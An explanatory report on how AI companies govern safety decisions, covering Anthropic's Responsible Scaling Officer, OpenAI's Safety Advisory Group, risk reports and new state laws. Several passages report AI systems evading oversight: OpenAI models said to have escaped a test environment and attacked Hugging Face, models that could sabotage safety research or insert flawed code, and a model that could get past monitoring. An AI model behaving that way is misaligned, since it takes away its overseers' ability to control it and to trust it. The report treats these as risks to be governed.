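# Safety governance inside AI companies: responsible officers, whistleblowing channels and public risk reports

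## What do AI companies' internal safety structures do, and how did they begin?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have set up internal structures to govern their safety decisions. At some, a named officer or a committee approves the development and release of models. Some give staff a confidential way to report breaches of the company's own rules, and some publish partly redacted reports on what their models can do and how dangerous they might be. The companies set up most of these structures voluntarily from 2023 onwards. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of them compulsory.

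Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Why insiders see the risks first

Before a frontier developer releases a model, it tests the model and usually starts using it within the company. Internal deployment means the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems. Some writers reserve the term for models that nobody outside the company can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) also include publicly available models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or testing other models.

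AI companies can have access to their own models long before the public does. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have worked with some newer models before customers could, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case because Anthropic published the dates. Early signs in training suggested that the model was unusually strong, and the company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, testing then showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and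 web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release and offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. It published the card on 7 April. In the six weeks between, the people who knew what the model could do were Anthropic's staff and the partners and outside testers it had chosen, some of them government bodies.

Internal use also turns up problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of staff a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured and that outsiders, who had no access to the model, could not have observed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole task rather than single steps, and then restored limited access.

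Some of the danger also arises inside the company, even without a public release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model doing AI research could distort safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or corrupt the training data of its successors if it pursued goals its developers did not intend or if someone had tampered with it. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, concluded that no governance of internal deployment existed. California has since begun requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to send the state summaries. But Charnock and colleagues find that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal deployments a company should disclose.

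The gap between what people inside and outside AI companies know about their models may widen. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. Twenty opinions are weak evidence, and participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from models and leaks by insiders. But if the half who expect secrecy are right, a company's own procedures will be the only check on some models for as long as they are in use.

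### What a frontier safety framework contains

Most of those procedures start from a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The idea came in 2023 from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

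In a typical framework, the company sets a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that would make a model dangerous. It tests the model for that ability and commits to particular safeguards if the model reaches the threshold.

For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, in force from May 2025, set a threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them. One way to test for this is an uplift trial, in which researchers measure how much better people do at a relevant task with the model's help. A model over the threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which leave the dangerous knowledge in the model but make it hard to get out. These include classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and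 block dangerous ones), limits on who gets access, and security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy.

Anthropic has since redrawn the threshold to separate known weapons from novel ones, but Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company still commits to at least these protections whatever its competitors do. OpenAI has two similar thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

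METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
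| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When the company will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
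| Updates | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

The count records only whether an element is present, which is a low bar. All twelve companies provide for revising their policy, but four set no condition for stopping development. Five make no stated effort to draw out a model's full ability when testing it, and without that effort a model can cross a threshold unnoticed. The frameworks also differ in focus, and METR notes that those of Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophic risks alone.

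### Deciding, reporting and publishing

People have to apply a safety framework, because test results are often ambiguous and somebody must judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. As of November 2026 people still make these judgments, even though AI systems do a growing share of the research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees among those who hold this power. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the RSP. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations to the executives. Boards of directors sit above both. The documents don't always make clear who has the final say. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies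 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and faulted some frameworks for lacking clear decision authority.

The internal structures make decisions and let staff report concerns, above all that the company is breaking its own framework. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for such reports. In February 2026 it added more ways to report, along with a way for employees to ask informal questions when they suspect a violation but are not sure they have seen one.

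The last function is publishing safety documents. A system card comes out with a model and describes its tests, abilities and safeguards. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its publicly deployed models together, plus internal models that add significant risk, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. The two kinds of document draw on each other. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act on goals their developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low". It referred readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reason, which was that incidents in security testing had left it less certain.

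Each function depends on the others. An officer who approves a release relies on test results produced by other people, who are the most likely to know if the tests were poor. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests under the first RSP had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which nobody could have told from the scores. A reporting channel lets an employee who notices such a problem report it to someone other than the manager whose launch depends on the result.

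Staff need a standard to judge the company's conduct against, and published rules and reports supply one. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Reports with employees who hold its regular internal clearance, so a fair number of people can compare the full text with the public version. Public reports remain largely self-reported, as Williams and Freund put it, and outsiders who see only the final text have to hope that someone inside the company would have objected if it were wrong.

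### From voluntary promises to law

Anthropic put the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect on 19 September 2023. It defined capability levels with matching safeguards, provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a Preparedness Framework marked "Beta". It tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. For each, OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. The framework also created the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged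 others' Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar.

Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The companies would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below those thresholds. They would also assign roles and resources for the work and report publicly on their progress, except where the information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out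 of proportion to the benefit. The commitments contain nothing on protecting employees who report concerns and have no means of enforcement. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had written a report for the summit, welcomed the pledge but told Tech Monitor that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

By 7 February 2025, the UK government had expanded its list of signatories to twenty organisations. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of them had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral and Zhipu, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. None of these eight was penalised for failing to do what it had promised.

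The total was still twelve when Williams and Freund counted in March 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), or at Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers outside the Seoul group. It also urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

Meanwhile, the early adopters kept rewriting their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of the RSP, in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. By November, METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4. In August, OpenAI described its 2023 framework as obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

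By then several legislatures had begun to make the practice mandatory. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments up to June 2026, finds the same four duties in all of them: have a framework, publish it (with redactions if needed), assess the risks and reduce them. It also finds that the bills that passed were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

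As a result, the leading developers now keep two sets of documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties alongside the RSP. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the same purpose in May 2026, and it keeps the practices that go further than the law requires in its Preparedness Framework. The two OpenAI documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the Frontier Governance Framework's coverage depends on how much computing power was used to train a model, so a model could fall under one and not the other.

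## What can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly approve the company's risk assessments and the model development and deployment plans that depend on them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, became RSO in October 2024 and appears to still hold the post.

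### The six duties

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) six duties and allows for more. The RSO shares some of these duties with others, including the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from Anthropic's shareholders that helps choose the board.

| Duty of the RSO | Who else has a part in it |
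|---|---|
| Proposing changes to the RSP | The chief executive proposes them with the RSO; the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT |
| Approving development and deployment decisions | The chief executive and, in one kind of case, the board and the LTBT |
| Reviewing major contracts | Nobody named |
| Overseeing implementation, including resources | Nobody named, though an outside party reviews compliance with procedure about once a year |
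| Receiving and addressing reports of noncompliance | At least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and a board member if the report concerns the RSO |
| Interpreting and applying the policy | Nobody named |

The RSO checks that the contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. Without that check, a sales team could promise a partner terms that the safeguards don't allow. Project Glasswing is roughly this kind of deployment partnership. Through it, Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Nvidia, limited access to Claude Mythos, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026).

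The RSO has to make sure the company allocates enough resources to carry out the policy. Anthropic sets no minimum budget or number of staff, so what counts as enough is a matter of judgment.

Interpretation is one of the six duties, and a lot can depend on it. One of the RSP's capability thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were advancing twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. It chose the first meaning in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it decided that steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress was steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

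A model over that threshold counts as "highly capable", and if its public Risk Report is significantly redacted, Anthropic must have an outside body review the report. The interpretation of one sentence can therefore determine whether outside review is required. Anthropic settled those two questions by amending the policy, which requires board approval. Questions that come up between amendments go to the RSO.

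The officer can also force more scrutiny of a report, without anyone's agreement, by judging that it is significantly redacted. The chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each make the same judgment alone.

### From draft to approval

Under the RSP's approval procedure for Risk Reports, Anthropic's subject experts first assess the risks and draft the report. They then ask for criticism from inside the company, particularly of weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. They usually also consult outsiders they trust. They may use the criticism to improve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

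The chief executive and the RSO receive the report along with the internal criticism and any outside comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting development or deployment plans can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. It calls for both to approve, which suggests that either can hold up a plan, but Anthropic does not state this explicitly.

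After approving the report, the executives promptly send it to the board and the LTBT with their decision and the internal criticism. The directors and trustees therefore learn of the decision after the executives have made it, but they can use the criticism to see whether the executives overrode a serious objection. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request an external review.

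Fewer employees now see the full report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, whereas earlier 3.x versions promised it to everyone with regular clearance. Others with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Observer put the company's headcount at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025.

This procedure applies to the periodic Risk Report, not to each new model. The RSO's general duty to approve deployments still covers releases between reports, but the policy does not require the same steps of drafting, criticism and notice to the board for them. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model it is using internally could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it must publish an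 analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to deploy that model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

### When the argument is that rivals pose the same risk

The two executives' approval is not enough in one situation, which involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. This means arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

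Suppose an Anthropic model could help a small team make a known biological weapon, but a rival already sells a model that would help them just as much. The absolute risk is high, but the marginal risk from Anthropic's model is small because the team could do the same damage without it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines the terms slightly differently. It defines absolute risk as the level the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's, and marginal risk as what Anthropic adds to the risk from everyone else.

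The RSP handles such arguments in two stages. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how much the comparison counted in the assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation

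If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report.

The extra check is justified because any developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all treat each other's risks as unavoidable, they can all go ahead while the total risk keeps growing. A company under commercial pressure will also find the argument attractive. But the policy neither defines a "major role" nor names anyone to decide when the argument has one, so the decision presumably falls to the RSO, who interprets the policy. The RSO may then be deciding whether their own approval is sufficient. The board and trustees could object when they see the report, but the executives would already have approved it.

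The first Risk Report probably did not need the extra approval, because its case for continued development does not seem to rest mainly on what rivals do. In the summary, Anthropic justified continuing by the low risks and by the good it can do from its position in the industry. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

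### How the post grew

The first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, created the post but left several important decisions to the board. The board approved the policy, and Anthropic announced that changes would also need the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board was also supposed to approve tests for dangerous abilities in advance, so that the results would show when a model needed stronger safeguards.

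Version 2.0, in October 2024, expanded the RSO's duties and dropped the prespecified tests. Staff instead had to make a positive case, using all the evidence they had, that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new version also added internal criticism and outside expert input on the assessments.

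Anthropic had just reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Among other problems, it found that staff had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy with tasks they considered better, without amending the policy. The policy was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, but concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking its compliance.

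The next versions made only small changes to the role. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, kept the RSO and let staff report possible noncompliance to the officer anonymously.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed what the officer has to judge. Earlier versions fixed the safeguards for each level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain, so the officer mainly had to check whether those safeguards were in place. Anthropic came to regard lists of controls for future models as too rigid. Under the 3.x versions, a Risk Report must estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Two people could agree on every test result and still reach different conclusions, so the chief executive and the RSO now have much more discretion.

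### Who holds the post

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer, was the first RSO. Kaplan took over in October 2024, as the company announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. By November 2025 McCandlish had become chief architect, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

The current policy does not name the officer, and the evidence that Kaplan remains in the post is indirect. Zvi Mowshowitz's critical reading of version 3.0, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capability, which makes sense only if that person is also the RSO. Kaplan was still chief science officer in October 2026, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO Dario*. No known announcement names a successor.

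Besides serving as RSO, Kaplan is chief science officer, guiding the long-term research agenda and, with other senior technical leaders, overseeing the development of the company's main models. Kaplan has also been a professor at Johns Hopkins University since 2012. The policy doesn't require the RSO to work full time on the role or to give up other responsibilities.

Much of the daily work must therefore fall to others. The website AI Productivity reported in 2024 that Anthropic was recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling. Anthropic also has a responsible scaling team. The tasks in its advertisement for a London post, *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, include tracking the main risks to meeting RSP commitments, running "fire drills" to find weak points in the process, and helping the RSO brief the executive team. These sources do not show how large the team is or whether its members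 can take a disagreement with the RSO to anyone else.

### Should a senior insider hold the post?

The best reason to choose someone like Kaplan is authority. Anthropic admits in the RSP that its safety goals can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A co-founder who helps run model development can get a research team to give up time or computing power much more easily than a compliance officer several levels down, and can insist on seeing the results.

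Technical knowledge is the other advantage of having an insider in the role. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, it said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Kaplan is a physicist who has worked on machine learning for years and helped develop constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow written principles. An outsider who knew less about how the company trains its models would rely more on the staff presenting the evidence.

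But the same facts create the conflict of interest. As RSO, Kaplan judges whether it is safe to continue with models whose development Kaplan oversees as chief science officer. Kaplan also has a great deal of money at stake, so a decision to hold back an important model could be personally costly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives Kaplan's holding as about 242 million shares at the end of September 2026, and Mint reported before the company's stock market debut that the listing could make the co-founders billionaires. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Kaplan also has a vote in the company through which the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

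The RSP restricts conflicts of this kind among outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The RSO faces no such restrictions, even though the RSO can approve or refuse and the reviewers can only comment.

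Critics have focused on how much the policy now depends on two people's judgment. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong argued that under version 2.0, safeguards now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" instead of the results of predefined tests. The commenter didn't consider the first version strict either, because it let Anthropic declare after the fact that a test had been too conservative. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about version 3.0, concluding that the policy's central principle is trust because it relies on flexible arguments and Anthropic can change it at any time.

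The RSO also helps rewrite the rules. When version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, Kaplan defended the change to Time magazine, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Kaplan may well have been right, but it is awkward for the person who enforces a limit to publicly advocate removing it.

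Anthropic has some checks on the officer. Staff can criticise a draft, the board and trustees see that criticism, and an employee with a complaint about the officer can take it to a director. The annual outside review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right. None of these people has to agree before an ordinary approval takes effect.

A senior insider seems well suited to getting the policy carried out, but not to judging alone whether the company's research should stop. The RSP gives both jobs to the same person. Sharing the final decision with the chief executive does little to fix this, because Amodei is also a co-founder with a large shareholding and has even more direct responsibility for the company's commercial success. The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss them, so it offers no protection to an officer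 who refuses a launch that the chief executive wants.

### Has the RSO stopped anything?

There is no known case of the RSO blocking or delaying a model. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has since listed the delay among the company's costly safety choices. But Observer describes the decision as one of the first made by Anthropic Labs, the experimental products unit led by Mike Krieger and Ben Mann. Krieger and Mann also oversee the model's limited rollout.

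The RSP may not have required the delay. None of its four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Mythos delay shows that Anthropic will hold back a valuable product, but it reveals little about whether the RSO could make the company do so if its other leaders objected.

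The lack of a known veto is only weak evidence that the officer never uses the power. Anthropic has to publish its reasons for going ahead with models, but the policy does not require it to announce when the RSO rejects a plan. An officer who is also chief science officer can raise objections long before a plan reaches the approval stage, and the researchers may change the plan in response.

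## Who makes the safety decisions at the other companies?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final safety decisions on the advice of a group of company leaders. Google DeepMind gives the job to internal councils, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon leave it to senior executives. xAI has assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers but has not made clear who approves a release. None of these companies has a post quite like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

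### How a decision reaches OpenAI's chief executive

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Before a deployment, staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report.

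The SAG uses the test results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores suggest that it may have, but the SAG also considers how reliable the tests were and any other evidence. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to misuse the model or a study in a biology laboratory.

For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards, and estimate how much risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and suggest changes.

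Suppose a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. Staff might propose training it to refuse such requests, monitoring users and banning those who keep trying. If testers could still get around the refusals, the SAG might recommend offering the model only to vetted laboratories. OpenAI wants the group's demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm, so a narrower release would usually be preferable to none.

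The SAG approves OpenAI's threat models (accounts of how a dangerous ability could lead to harm) and decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. But it can only make recommendations about releases. The chief executive or the designated person accepts or rejects its recommendations, decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, and provides the resources to carry out the framework.

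OpenAI states that its executives can also make decisions without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". The executives appoint the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. OpenAI wants a mix of continuity and fresh views, which is a reasonable aim. But a member who opposes an important launch may need the people who want that launch to reappoint them.

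On paper, Anthropic's RSO has a stronger position than OpenAI's SAG because Anthropic's policy calls for the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's. But the SAG brings several people's judgment to a decision, and OpenAI has committed to documenting its decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, so an executive who overrules the group can't easily hide it from them, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information.

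The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

OpenAI's process also differs from Anthropic's in who must approve a release justified by the argument that a rival has already created the same risk. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework does not require the board to approve such an argument, so the chief executive could accept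 it on the SAG's advice.

### Who is responsible under the law?

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, assigns responsibility to companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments.

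This adds a second board without explaining how it fits with the first. Neither framework specifies who would prevail if the Irish directors objected to a release that the chief executive and the SSC supported, or whether OpenAI could then release the model everywhere except Europe.

The legal document also covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths. It includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI says that recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform its reasons for accepting these risks, "as available and appropriate". This requirement is looser than the one for the three tracked categories, which calls for formal reports and recommendations.

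### From research to staff use to release

Somebody may also have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use inside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to some internal deployments, mainly of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what AI can do. A model at the High threshold for cyberattacks also needs protection against misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

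OpenAI has since described a more general procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from other systems. Employees can use it for practical work after the first review, and the public or selected customers can use it after the second.

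These reviews apply when a model moves from research to staff use, even if it is not a great advance on the last one. But OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. A researcher asking to release a model to colleagues might therefore need the SAG's advice, or only a safety team's approval. This uncertainty is important because the public knows little about the model at that stage.

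OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It described full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of ability makes models' behaviour hard to predict.

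Under a capability threshold, a decision-maker first judges whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing. A safety case instead requires staff to show why continuing is safe, and someone has to look for flaws in their reasoning. The result depends heavily on whether that person is independent of the team that wants to continue.

Some decisions now have to be made much faster than a committee can meet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably broken a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is sensible because staff on call can stop a dangerous run while they investigate. A release still requires a decision from more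 senior people.

### Has OpenAI replaced the Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by late November 2026. In its August post it promised to "evolve" the framework and take a broader approach to safety during training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. (Hugging Face is an online platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's models had attacked in July after escaping a test environment.)

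OpenAI kept applying the old thresholds in the meantime. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Later that month, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for its new safety practices. The posts listed on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include a new version of its rules for model behavior and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new Preparedness Framework.

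OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the model in the framework's three tracked categories. According to passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and High for self-improvement and for biological and chemical weapons. It was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for self-improvement.

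OpenAI's April 2025 framework still seems to be the official account of who makes safety decisions, even though the company has added reviews and safety cases that the framework does not mention. Working out the SAG's present role requires combining the framework with blog posts written more than a year later.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG depends on the quality of the reports it receives. When OpenAI created the group in December 2023, it gave the technical work to a Preparedness team it had set up two months earlier. The team tested frontier models and wrote the reports that the SAG and the executives would rely on, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

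In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July (repeated in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risks and cyberattacks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) added that nobody seemed to have lost their job, but that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

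OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Next Web admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web updated its article.

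Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate subjects, but they disagree over whether those people still make up a team. Some evidence suggests that more than the name changed. In May, the Frontier Governance Framework listed a Head of Preparedness, separately from the Head of Safety Systems, among the people who could propose amendments. OpenAI's August statement mentioned three subject leaders and Jain, but no Head of Preparedness. The post may still exist, since the statement was short and answered a different question.

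Splitting the work by subject helps because judging a biology test takes different knowledge from judging a hacking test. But the dangers interact. OpenAI warns in its Preparedness Framework that a model good at both hacking and acting on its own could get past the company's monitoring and weaken its defences against every other risk. A biology specialist might not notice this. The SAG can still compare the subjects, but it would be relying on reports that other people had prepared separately.

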